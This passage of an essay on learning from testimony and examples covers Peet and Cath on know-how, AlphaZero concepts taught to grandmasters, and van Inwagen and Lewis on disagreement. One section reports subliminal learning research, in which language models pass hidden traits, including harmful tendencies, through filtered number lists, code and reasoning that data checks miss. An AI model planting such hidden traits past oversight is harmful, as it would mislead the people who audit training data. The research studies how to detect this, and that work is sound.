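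Sally has learned where the house is, but Peet argues that her knowing how to find it does not depend on knowing that fact. Peet changes the story so that Mark is the only honest person in a city of liars and Sally meets him by luck. Many philosophers would say that she then does not know where the house is, because she could so easily have been misled. Peet thinks she still knows how to find it. This step is less convincing than the original example because it relies on disputed intuitions about luck.

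Poston explains the easy cases differently. He argues that an experienced fisherman who is told how to tie a new knot learns only how one ought to tie it, and relies on his existing skill with knots to do so. Peet responds with the example of a man who has never tied a knot. Someone tells him to fold a piece of string over itself, pass the end under the resulting loop and pull tight. If he can keep all this in mind, he can tie an overhand knot. He already knows how to handle string and follow instructions, but Peet says that if this meant he had gained no new know-how, almost nobody would ever gain any, even by practice.

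Peet explains the bicycle case by saying that Hannah has not fully understood what Bill told her. Good instructions for riding would mention sensations of balance that she has never had. Peet thinks that if she understood the instructions completely, she would know how to ride, even if she were not yet physically able to. On this view, people can in principle learn to cycle from testimony, but they hardly ever can in practice, since someone like Hannah would probably have to get on a bicycle to understand what she had been told.

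Both sides expect Hannah to fall off and Sally to find the house. The outcomes differ because of what each of them can already do. In *Intellectualism and Testimony*, Cath gives the example of a door that opens when someone enters the code 4359 and pulls the handle up. Hannah can already press keys and pull handles, so once Bill tells her the code, she knows how to open the door. A direct test would be to give the same instructions to people with different experience and see who succeeded without practice. Collins did not run such a test, but he found that the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on the expertise it already had. Similarly, the page on chick sexing worked at once because its readers could already tell a bulge from a hollow.

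### Whether this counts against intellectualism

Poston claims only that know-how is generally harder to pass on than facts, so a few easy cases do not refute him. But even if he is right, intellectualism may survive, because facts are not always easy to pass on either, as Grimm (2019) points out in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*.

Cath replies that Bill never had the knowledge Hannah needs. To know how to ride, Hannah would have to know, of some way of riding, that she could ride in that way in her normal physical condition. She has never practised, so there is no such fact for anyone to know or pass on. Bill knows the corresponding fact about himself and can tell her, but that does not help her ride. With the door, the fact about Hannah is true before Bill says anything, so he only has to tell her.

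This gives intellectualists a consistent account of both cases, but it does not show that they are right. The fact about Hannah becomes true only once practice has given her the ability to ride, and a follower of Ryle can say that this ability was what she lacked. In *Social Epistemology and Knowing-How*, Cath accepts that either side can explain why know-how is often hard to get from words.

Peet thinks that testimonial know-how raises problems for both sides. Intellectualists usually hold that Sally learns a fact about herself, that this is a way for *me* to find the house. Mark cannot think Sally's "I" thoughts, so if intellectualists are right, a hearer can gain knowledge from testimony without sharing the speaker's thought, which many philosophers of testimony assume is impossible.

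In another version of the case, Mark is dishonest. He has no idea where the composer lived and sends Sally to a pretty red house he has noticed, which happens to be the right one. She can now get there, but Peet says she does not know how to find the composer's house, because her success would be a matter of luck. If so, ability is not enough for know-how, and those who equate the two are wrong.

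Peet may not be right about this. Hawley suggested that people usually judge know-how by performance and pay less attention to how someone acquired it. If a physicist could build one working laser after another, few colleagues would deny that he knew how just because the person who first advised him had been bluffing.

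## Learning from a machine's examples: AlphaZero's chess and hidden traits in language models

The Glasgow physicists could watch Checkhov at work and ask him questions. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that became stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself. It picks a move and predicts how the game will continue, but gives no reasons. Players who study its games for ideas tend to find ones that resemble what they already know. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead looked for new ideas inside the program and tried to teach them to four grandmasters without describing them.

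### Finding a concept inside the network

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network turns a chess position into a long list of numbers at each layer, and uses these to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. The search uses the suggestions to explore possible continuations and picks the best. Schut and colleagues assumed that a chess concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, meaning a list of weights, one for each number in a layer. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly a position shows the concept.

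To find such a direction, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with a worse one it had explored. If the chosen plan aims at something, such as more room for the pieces, the score for that thing should be higher along the chosen line than along the worse one. They therefore required that at every step t

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

where v is the list of weights, z⁺(t) is the network's activity t moves into the chosen line, and z⁻(t) is its activity at the same point in the worse line. For a plan that aims to avoid something, the inequality runs the other way. Many lists of weights can meet these conditions, so the researchers took the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. They narrowed the choice further by adding worse lines that branched off a move or two later.

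A direction found in this way might represent something every club player knows, or a quirk of one position. To exclude common knowledge, Schut and colleagues looked only at positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo rating scale, meaning the stronger should score about 60 per cent against the weaker, so their disagreements probably involved things the program had learned late.

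The researchers then tested whether each concept could be taught. They collected positions that illustrated it and used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student. This version chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20 per cent of those positions. They trained the student to imitate the finished program on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts. For concepts that passed, 50 rounds of training on a small set of positions could bring the student to a level that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play to reach. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

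To test whether each concept was new, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network. They tried to rebuild the concept's direction from the main patterns of activity in each set, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the closer match. That removed another 27.1 per cent. A concept that passes is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but it may not be new to grandmasters, who could know it and rarely play it because they think it unsound.

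### Four grandmasters

All four players held or had held world championship titles. Each first attempted 12 to 16 puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated, and finally attempted new puzzles illustrating the same concepts. The researchers never labelled the concepts. They counted a puzzle as solved if the player found AlphaZero's move.

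| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) before and 24 of 51 (47 per cent) after. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, results this varied imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the evidence for an improvement is moderate.

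Even if the improvement is real, it may not have come from learning the concepts. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two sets at random. The players may also have learned only that the answer was usually a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it is less of a concern with players who constantly look for unobvious moves. They could have checked by showing some players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, as they did with the student networks. They could not compare the players with one another, because each player worked on different concepts. The researchers call the trial a proof of concept. The results give some reason to think that the best human players can move closer to AlphaZero's choices after a dozen or so worked examples, but do not establish which ideas the players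 picked up.

### What the players could say

One of the concepts shows why the puzzles were hard. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first and retreated to e3 only after Black attacked it by pushing a pawn to h6. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, though the detour seems to waste time. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn were not on h6. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

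The players could explain individual moves well. In another puzzle for the same concept, the grandmaster gave ordinary chess reasons for a quiet queen move: it kept a black knight out of e4, protected f4 and prepared a later pawn advance, which the grandmaster called "not natural". It is much harder to say what the two puzzles have in common, and Schut and colleagues do not report that any player did. They suggest that the concept uses tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, but warn that this may not capture it. Their description would also fit many games, just as a description of brown hair and a long chin fits many men.

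They suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word, because existing words lead people back to existing ideas. That may be right, but a failed first attempt to describe a concept is weak evidence that it needs a new word. Psychologists looked at Canfield's chick pictures for years and missed a rule that takes a minute to read. The list of weights already states the concept exactly, but reading it is as useless to a person as reading a digital photograph written out as numbers.

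The grandmasters nevertheless received much more than a verdict. Someone who plays through the line after the bishop move can see what the pawn on h6 changes and look for a better defence for Black. To that extent the player learns at first hand, which Hills calls propagation. The player may still have to trust the program's evaluation where the line ends in a position only slightly better for White.

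### A liking for owls, learned from numbers

AlphaZero's positions are examples of the ideas they teach, but a language model can also pick up a trait from examples unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) turned a language model into a "teacher", for instance by instructing it to love owls. They had the teacher continue lists of numbers, such as 285, 574, 384, and discarded answers that contained anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists and asked this "student" about its favourite animal.

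The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Its press release, Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), reports that students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for students whose teacher had no favourite. The new preference can affect the whole answer. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example of a student that replied "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

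Harmful tendencies passed on in the same way. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that gave harmful answers began to give harmful answers too, although the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Traits also passed through computer code and through written reasoning about math problems, even when the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless.

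Cloud and colleagues tried to find the traits in the data. They read many examples, asked language models to classify them, and put examples in a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait by reading them. None of these methods worked reliably. Training on the lists changes a model in a way that reading them does not, so the process is closer to what Ryle called drill than to instruction.

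### Why a shared starting model matters

Lists of numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, gave the trait to students based on the same model but not to students based on Qwen2.5, an Alibaba model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, and Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model. If the lists contained a subtle reference to owls, they should have affected other models too.

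They also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, in many small steps, each in the direction that most quickly reduces the error on the training examples. The theorem shows that if a student and a teacher start from the same parameters, a single, sufficiently small step of imitating the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the examples are about.

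In outline, let d be the small change in parameters that turned the starting model into the teacher. Let J be a table of how much each output on the training examples changes when each parameter changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about Jd, and this is the error that the student has to reduce. Training converts the error back into a change of parameters by using the same table in reverse (written Jᵀ), so the student's step is proportional to JᵀJd. Multiplying this step by d shows whether it goes in the teacher's direction:

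d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student never steps away from the teacher. It steps towards the teacher whenever d changes the outputs on the training examples, whether those examples are numbers or sentences about owls. If the student started from other parameters, it would have a different table, K, and the product would be (Kd) · (Jd). This can be negative, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

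Fine-tuning takes many steps, but the theorem covers only one. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, examined the later steps with an experiment that Cloud and colleagues had devised. It uses a small network that reads handwritten digits, with one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learns to read digits using the digit outputs. The student learns only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise, so it never trains on a digit. As *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) points out, the two sets of outputs are connected only through the layers they share.

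Over 100 runs, the students read an average of 55 per cent of digits correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. On about 78 per cent of training steps, the change that improved imitation also pointed slightly towards better digit reading. The overlap was tiny, with an average cosine of 0.0075 between the two directions (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). Yet when Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from each step, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, while the students matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the theorem describes the actual cause of the students' digit reading in this small network.

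The theorem shows that a shared start is enough for some movement towards the teacher, but leaves open whether traits can pass without one. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that they can, though much more weakly. They used Pythia-160M, a small language model available in versions with different random starting parameters and different orders of training data. They counted the students that came to favour the target animal more than any comparison student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students met this criterion, and the animal's probability typically rose by 35 percentage points among them. When the models differed in both starting parameters and data order, 19 per cent met it, with a typical rise of 0.8 points. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after training long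 enough to damage the student's general command of language.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the trait, much like an AlphaZero concept, corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity. They identified the direction by measuring the average shift in activity when the model's instructions included a line such as "You love cats." Training on the teacher's numbers gave the student a similar direction. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, the student hardly picked up the trait. When they added it to a model without the instruction, that model's numbers passed the trait on. Schut and colleagues could use their directions to pick out chess positions where a concept was at work, whereas a liking for cats affects a list of numbers only through the peculiarities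 of one network.

Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. Blank and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters, but Tang and colleagues also produced it by training all of a model's parameters.

### What a reader can get from the numbers

The lists do contain information about the trait. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, preserving only how often each number occurred. These artificial lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in another family, OLMo. Earlier researchers had found that shuffling the numbers largely destroyed the effect in larger models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains this by comparing the teacher to a random network, in which slightly different outputs can have quite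 different causes. Even where frequencies carry most of the signal, a reader cannot tell which frequencies are associated with cats.

Someone who has the original model can work out the hidden trait from the numbers. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) reasoned that if an instruction shaped the numbers, the model should assign them a higher probability under that instruction than under any other. They searched for the text that made the lists of numbers most probable. Their method first adjusts an artificial input not made of words, then asks the model to put that input into words, and keeps the sentences that best predict the numbers. In 18 of 20 runs the resulting text named the right animal, and one text described an assistant with "a profound love for cats".

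Hu and colleagues instead had another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, propose instructions after seeing examples and the scores of earlier proposals, but it never named the animal in 20 runs. Their own method recovered the trait even from lists that had barely changed the students trained on them, so examples can contain evidence of a trait without passing it on. The method was much less reliable when the researchers had given the teacher its trait by directly altering its internal activity.

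The lists are therefore evidence about the teacher, but only someone with the original model can work out their likelihood ratio and so use the evidence. A company that checks training data by reading it or filtering out suspicious words could miss a harmful trait. Cloud and colleagues conclude that safety tests need to examine more than a model's behaviour.

Their theorem also bears on how Schut and colleagues selected chess concepts. The student in the teachability test was an earlier version of AlphaZero, so learning to imitate its teacher on almost any positions might have improved its play. Random positions helped much less, which suggests that the chosen positions taught something in particular. The grandmasters are a stricter test because they share no parameters with AlphaZero. Whatever they learned from it had to come from what they could see on the board.

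## Van Inwagen and Lewis: disagreement over an insight that cannot be stated

A grandmaster who doubts one of AlphaZero's moves can play through the line on a board, but philosophers who disagree can only offer each other arguments, and often each side already knows them all. Peter van Inwagen, an American metaphysician, saw that he was in this position with David Lewis. In *Quam dilecta* (1994) and *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything on Insufficient Evidence?* (1996), he asked how he could be justified in holding three views that Lewis rejected. Van Inwagen believed that nobody acts freely if the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, that unrealised possibilities are not physical objects, and that people do not extend through time the way they extend through space.

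Van Inwagen thought Lewis was formidably intelligent and perfectly understood every argument van Inwagen could offer. His "best guess" was that he had some insight into the matters they disputed that Lewis lacked, and that he did not know how to communicate it, since he had already tried everything he could. He was confident only that there was some good answer to the question of how he could justifiably disagree with Lewis, because he thought that otherwise nobody could justifiably take sides on a disputed question in philosophy, or on a political question that divides equally well-informed people, such as whether capital punishment deters crime.

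Van Inwagen was objecting to a double standard in how critics of religion used the Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford's rule that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. They applied the rule to religious believers but not to philosophers or supporters of political parties. Van Inwagen asked these critics what they meant by evidence. If they meant things that anyone can examine, such as photographs, meter readings and written arguments, then evidence good enough to settle the question of free will should have brought careful philosophers much closer to agreement than they are. If they also counted insight that cannot be communicated, they could not be confident that no religious believer had any.

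He did not claim to have shown that any of these beliefs was justified, and the dilemma does not show that incommunicable insight exists. The first half of the dilemma also assumes that good evidence convinces most competent people who study it. But Canfield's pictures of chicks contained good evidence about the sex of each bird, and psychologists looked at them for decades without seeing it.

### Evidence without words, for now

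Van Inwagen later made a weaker claim. In 2009 he explained that a person need only be unable to articulate the evidence at the time they have it, even if it could in principle be articulated (quoted in Bögner, Meyer and colleagues 2018, *Rational Peer Disagreement upon Sufficient Evidence*). A year later he gave examples (quoted in Whitaker 2020, *The Epistemology of Disagreement*). He sometimes knew that his wife was angry when no one else did, and could not explain how. His other examples were chick sexers and mathematicians who feel certain of a proposition and only later find a proof.

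The weaker claim is easy to accept, since Biederman and Shiffrar did find words for something that an expert sexer could only circle. But in most of these examples, people can check the judgement independently, by asking the wife, cutting open the chick or looking for a proof. That is how others know that the judge had evidence and not just a strong conviction. Nobody can check in a comparable way whether van Inwagen was right about free will.

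Van Inwagen had doubts himself. If a quirk of his brain gave him evidence that other philosophers lacked, he wondered whether it was the same quirk in every dispute. If it was, he would be claiming a generally superior mind. If each dispute involved a different quirk, he would have been remarkably lucky. A philosopher who took the right side in ten evenly balanced disputes by luck would have beaten odds of 1,023 to 1. Whitaker replies that people need to appeal to private evidence only in the rare cases where they have already shared all they can. That reduces the coincidence, since the odds against being right by luck in three such disputes are only 7 to 1, but it gives no reason to think that van Inwagen was the lucky one.

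Van Inwagen's insight might be an additional piece of evidence, like the look of a chick to an expert chick sexer, or it might be a better judgement of how strongly the familiar arguments support their conclusions. In the second case, Lewis had all the evidence and misjudged it. Van Inwagen wrote of the insight mainly as evidence, but the distinction matters because some of the best-known replies to him are more plausible on one reading than on the other.

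### Lewis could say the same

In *Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis*, the economist Robin Hanson called van Inwagen's position a clear case of bias. Hanson thought that someone who disagrees with a cleverer person and has no further argument to offer should at least be much less certain. One reader replied that the warning could equally apply to disagreeing with van Inwagen, who had called Lewis formidable but had not called him the better philosopher. The reader's point is more serious, because if van Inwagen can explain the disagreement by an insight of his own, Lewis can do the same, and no listener could tell which one had it.

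Hanson also discussed Phillip Bricker, who disagreed with Lewis about whether only our own world is actual. Bricker accepted that another person could share his evidence, concepts and powers of reasoning and still reach the opposite view. He nevertheless claimed to know that he was right, because "the light of reason" shone on him and not on the other person. Van Inwagen's suggestion is more modest, since he thinks the two sides may have different evidence.

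*Reasonable Disagreement*, a reply to Hanson, sets out an argument on van Inwagen's behalf. Communicable beliefs cannot adequately explain why philosophers disagree so much, and there is no reason to think philosophers are irrational. Their evidence must therefore include things they cannot communicate, some of which are insights and some of which are errors that feel just like insights. Nothing van Inwagen and Lewis have said to each other has exposed either man's supposed insight as an error, so both can reasonably keep their views.

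This may explain how two reasonable people come to disagree, but it is less clear that both can stay as confident once they have talked. Feldman (2007), in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, gives an example. Early hears a forecast of rain at six o'clock and goes to bed. Late stays up and hears a revised forecast of dry weather. The next morning they disagree, and both beliefs are reasonable. If Late then mentions the revised forecast, Early can no longer reasonably expect rain. Van Inwagen cannot pass on his insight as Late passes on a forecast, but he and Lewis can each tell the other that they have one. *Reasonable Disagreement* even grants that neither man can tell a real insight from a false one by how it feels.

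Feldman thinks that hearing about the other person's insight is enough to change what each should believe. He imagines two people standing at a window, each of whom knows that the other is honest and has good eyesight. One seems to see the dean in the middle of the quad, and the other sees nobody there. Neither can give the other their visual experience. Yet once they have told each other what they see, Feldman says, both should suspend judgement, because they know that something has gone wrong with one of them but don't know which.

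His general principle is that "evidence of evidence is evidence", or, more carefully, that evidence that there is evidence for a claim is itself evidence for the claim. The short version is not always true if it means that when one fact supports a second and the second supports a third, the first supports the third. Learning that a playing card is black makes it more likely to be the ace of spades, and if it is the ace of spades it is certainly an ace, but the probability that a black card is an ace is still 1 in 13. This example does not refute the careful version. If someone else has looked at the card, learning that it is black does not make it more likely that what they saw supports its being an ace.

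Even the careful version doesn't specify how strong the second-hand evidence is. Feldman describes two detectives who know that either Lefty or Righty committed a crime, but not both. One has evidence against Lefty, and the other against Righty. If each learns that the other's evidence is as good as her own, both should suspend judgement. Whitaker objects that a detective cannot know that the other's evidence is as good as hers if the evidence is private. She knows only that it convinced her colleague. He concludes that she may usually give more weight to how things seem to her than to a report of how they seem to someone else.

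Whitaker is right that knowing about an insight is different from having it. But van Inwagen knows no more about how often his own insights of this kind are correct than about how often Lewis's are. He would feel the force of his own insight and only hear about Lewis's even if his own were mistaken. Whitaker describes a similar case from the philosopher David Christensen, in which two friends with equally reliable watches find that the watches differ by ten minutes. Neither friend should trust a watch merely because he is the one wearing it. Christensen holds that anyone who favours one side in a disagreement needs a reason that is independent of the matter in dispute.

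Whitaker thinks this requirement is too strict, because it would make a man set aside his sense that his wife is angry as soon as her sister disagreed. It would also make a savant who has never got a sum wrong ignore how obvious his answer seems when another savant gets a different one. But, as Whitaker admits in a note, the husband and the savant have long records of being right. Those records are independent reasons to trust them, so the examples are weak objections to Christensen's requirement. Neither van Inwagen nor Lewis has such a record on the metaphysics of free will.

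### Whether the two had the same evidence

Van Inwagen might escape the symmetry objection if he and Lewis were less alike than it assumes. Philosophers call people "epistemic peers" when they are equally familiar with the evidence on a question and equally good at judging it. King (2012), in *Disagreement*, argues that such pairs are very rare. He imagines two scrupulous philosophers, Peter and David, who read the same books, attend the same conferences and keep matching logs of the hours they spend thinking about free will. Hardly anyone does this, so most philosophers who disagree have not shared even their arguments completely. If intuitions also count as evidence, these measures would not ensure that Peter and David had the same evidence, because reporting an intuition does not give it to the hearer.

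*Religious Disagreements and Epistemic Rationality* (2013) similarly objects to Feldman that people with different starting points will typically disagree about what the evidence is and how to weigh it. Feldman answers that people can bring their starting points into the open too, and then need a reason to prefer their own. The objection seems right about how people argue. Feldman's demand for a reason is fair, though people may have none to offer beyond the fact that one starting point seems right.

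King thinks the problem remains even though peers are rare. If van Inwagen and Lewis had different evidence, van Inwagen would still need a reason to think his was better. People often can't tell whether they are better placed than those who disagree with them, and King thinks this alone calls their beliefs into question. So even if Lewis may not be van Inwagen's exact peer because the insight is private, that privacy also keeps van Inwagen from finding out which of them is better informed.

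### Responding to the arguments themselves

In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), Thomas Kelly argues that once someone has thoroughly examined the evidence, an equally capable person's disagreement is not in itself a reason to change a belief or become less confident in it. Two people who were equally likely to judge the evidence well may not judge it equally well, just as one of two equally skilled chess players may win a game. The reasonable person is usually the one whose belief the evidence in fact supports.

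Kelly tests this with Newcomb's problem. A player can take a closed box alone, or take both it and an open box that holds a small, certain prize. A very reliable predictor has put a large prize in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or both. Kelly imagines a world in which the arguments are the same as in ours, but everyone who has studied them happens to favour taking one box. He doubts that a student who knows all the arguments should reach a different conclusion in that world than in ours. If she shouldn't, then a count of opinions adds nothing to the evidence she already has from the arguments.

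This is persuasive about a student who can be sure of weighing the arguments correctly, but real students can't be sure of that. Kelly himself says that people are extremely fallible about what their evidence supports. If so, other people's conclusions can help someone find a mistake even when those people offer no new argument. For example, if two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers, both have reason to do the sum again, even though neither friend's answer is a step in the other's calculation.

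Van Inwagen and Lewis disagreed about how a thing can have one shape today and another tomorrow. Lewis thought that the thing must have different parts at different times, for reasons that depended on his other metaphysical views. In its defence of van Inwagen, *Reasonable Disagreement* observes that adding "Lewis disagrees" to his premises would add nothing to his argument, like "an idle cog" in a machine. That is true of the premises, but the paper overlooks that Lewis's disagreement is relevant to how sure van Inwagen should be that he has assessed them properly.

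Kelly's view is also a poor defence of van Inwagen's insight if that insight is additional evidence. Kelly agrees that people should give weight to a belief that probably rests on evidence they lack. If van Inwagen explains the disagreement by saying that philosophers have private evidence, he should suspect that Lewis has some too. Kelly's argument helps van Inwagen only if the insight is a better judgement of evidence that he and Lewis share. Even then, it does not help anyone else decide between them. A student who cannot follow the arguments about free will and hears only that van Inwagen and Lewis disagree cannot tell which of them judged the evidence correctly.

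Feldman later moved somewhat closer to this approach. In a 2009 paper on evidence about evidence, he argued that there is no true general rule for responding to disagreement, beyond the rule that people should believe what their evidence supports. But he still thought learning about the existence or quality of other evidence could greatly change what someone should believe.

### Intuitions about necessary truths

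Van Inwagen's insight also differs from the other examples in its connection to the facts. The woman at the station recognises her brother because light from his face reaches her eyes. If another man were standing there, she would probably react differently. If people cannot be free in a determined world, this is presumably a necessary truth, one that could not have been otherwise. It is unclear how such a fact could cause anyone to have an intuition, or what intuition van Inwagen would have had if people could be free in a determined world.

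Paul Benacerraf raised a similar problem about mathematics in *Mathematical Truth* (1973). If knowing something requires a causal connection with it, and numbers do not cause anything, it is hard to see how anyone knows about numbers. The likelihood ratio is also difficult to apply to a necessary truth, because there are no cases where it is false to compare with those where it is true.

Van Inwagen touches on this when he considers whether philosophers are entitled to looser standards than geologists because the world would look the same whether or not a philosophical claim were true. He doubts that it would look the same if a necessary truth were false. He adds that nobody allows mathematicians looser standards on the grounds that the world would look the same with or without a greatest prime number. This is a good reason to keep the standards, but it does not explain how an intuition could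 meet them.

Lewis's own theory of knowledge cannot explain what van Inwagen would have had that Lewis lacked. The theory requires evidence to eliminate the relevant possibilities of error. If either philosopher's view of free will is a necessary truth, there are no such possibilities for that view, so everyone trivially meets the condition, including the philosopher who rejects it.

Mathematics suggests a partial answer. A mathematician may have hunches about hundreds of propositions, many of which someone later proves or refutes. Colleagues can then count how often the hunches were right without knowing what caused them. They also don't have to imagine that a true theorem is false, because they are comparing different propositions, some true and some false. If the hunches were often right, colleagues have a reason to take the next one seriously, provided it concerns the same sort of question.

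Some mathematical hunches cannot be checked this way. Van Inwagen mentions that Kurt Gödel was convinced that the number of points on a line is aleph-two, the third-smallest infinite size. No one can prove or refute this from the standard axioms of set theory. Gödel's success elsewhere is some reason to take his conviction seriously, but a question that the axioms leave open may be quite unlike the ones he settled. Claims about free will are even harder to assess, because philosophers have no agreed set of settled cases to compare them with.

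The missing causal link therefore does not by itself show that philosophical intuitions are worthless. But it does remove the usual explanation of why an intuition might be reliable, and philosophy has little to replace that explanation.

### What exchanging probabilities can do

Van Inwagen and Lewis could still tell each other how confident they were. In some circumstances, a number expressing that confidence can convey everything that matters, even without the evidence behind it.

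Suppose that two people start with even odds on some claim. Each then sees a different piece of evidence and becomes 80 per cent confident. Odds of 4 to 1 mean that each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the pieces are independent, in the sense that neither affects the probability of the other once it is given whether the claim is true, the ratios can be multiplied:

1 × 4 × 4 = 16

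Odds of 16 to 1 are a probability of about 94 per cent. Each person should therefore become more confident after hearing that the other is equally confident, even without knowing what the other saw.

If they both saw the same evidence, it counts only once, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 and both should remain 80 per cent confident. Each might reasonably become more confident that 80 per cent is the right response to the evidence, but the claim itself is no more probable. The two conversations could be word for word the same, so we cannot tell from the numbers alone which answer is right.

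In *Updating on the Credences of Others* (2016), Kenny Easwaran and colleagues propose a simple rule for using other people's credences, or degrees of belief. Someone who has a credence of p, and learns that another person has a credence of q, should move to

pq ÷ [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

This amounts to multiplying their odds. Two people who are each at 80 per cent both rise to 94 per cent. Someone at 80 per cent who meets someone at 60 per cent should rise to about 86, because the second person also has some evidence for the claim. Meeting someone at 50 per cent would leave their credence unchanged. If the people at 80 and 60 per cent averaged their credences instead, both would end at 70 per cent, and the less confident person's support would have counted against the claim.

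Easwaran and colleagues offer the rule as a manageable approximation. To follow Bayes' rule fully, a hearer would need to know how likely the speaker would be to report each possible credence if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. Their rule needs only the two credences, but this simplification can lead to badly wrong results.

For example, it treats even odds as the starting point. Suppose instead that both people began at 90 per cent, and that each saw independent evidence against the claim and fell to 80. Their starting odds were 9 to 1, and each now has odds of 4 to 1, so each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4/9. Together they should have odds of

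9 × 4/9 × 4/9 = 16/9

which is a probability of 64 per cent. The rule would have taken them up to 94. "I am 80 per cent sure" can therefore report evidence for a claim or against it, depending on how sure the speaker was before.

### Why agreement can leave evidence unused

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the economist Robert Aumann proved that people in such exchanges cannot have different probabilities for the same claim if they meet three conditions, which Kelly lists. They must revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, have the same prior probabilities (those they would hold before receiving any private evidence), and have common knowledge of their current opinions. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's opinion, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

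In outline, the proof starts with all the possibilities that Ann and Bob's common knowledge leaves open. Ann's private evidence would narrow these down to one of several groups. Because her opinion is common knowledge, she must give the claim the same probability, p, in every group, so its probability across all the groups together is also p. Bob's evidence divides the same possibilities into different groups, but by the same reasoning his probability, q, must also hold across all of them. Since they began with the same priors, the claim has only one probability across the whole set, so p equals q.

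Aumann's theorem describes people whose opinions are already common knowledge. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) how people could make their opinions common knowledge by talking. Two people with the same priors take turns announcing their probabilities, and each revises after hearing the other. If there are only finitely many things either might have learned, they will agree after finitely many announcements.

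Suppose that someone draws a number from 1 to 9, each equally likely, and Ann and Bob want to know whether it is either 3 or 4. Ann will learn only whether the number is in the range 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and Bob will learn only whether it is in the range 1–4, in the range 5–8, or is 9. Both of them know how the numbers are grouped for each person. The number is 1, so Ann learns that it is between 1 and 3, and Bob learns that it is between 1 and 4.

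Ann says "one third". Bob says "one half". Ann repeats "one third", and Bob now changes his answer to one third. He could not have done so after her first announcement, because she would also have said "one third" if she had learned that the number was between 4 and 6. But in that case, when Bob said "one half", she would have realised that the number was 4 and become certain. By repeating herself, she tells him that it is not 4.

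In this example, Bob learns as much from the numbers alone as he would have from Ann's evidence, but this is not always the case. Suppose that Ann sees one fair coin and Bob sees another, and they want to know whether the coins match. Whatever Ann sees, there is a 50 per cent chance that Bob's coin shows the same side, and the same is true for Bob. Both say "50 per cent", and they learn nothing by repeating it. Each would have said this whether or not the coins matched, so the likelihood ratio is 1. But if Ann said "heads" and Bob said "tails", they would know that the coins did not match.

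Ann and Bob agree completely, which is consistent with Aumann's theorem. The theorem guarantees that their probabilities will be the same, but not that they will use all their evidence. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis recognised the difference between exchanging opinions and sharing the information behind them.

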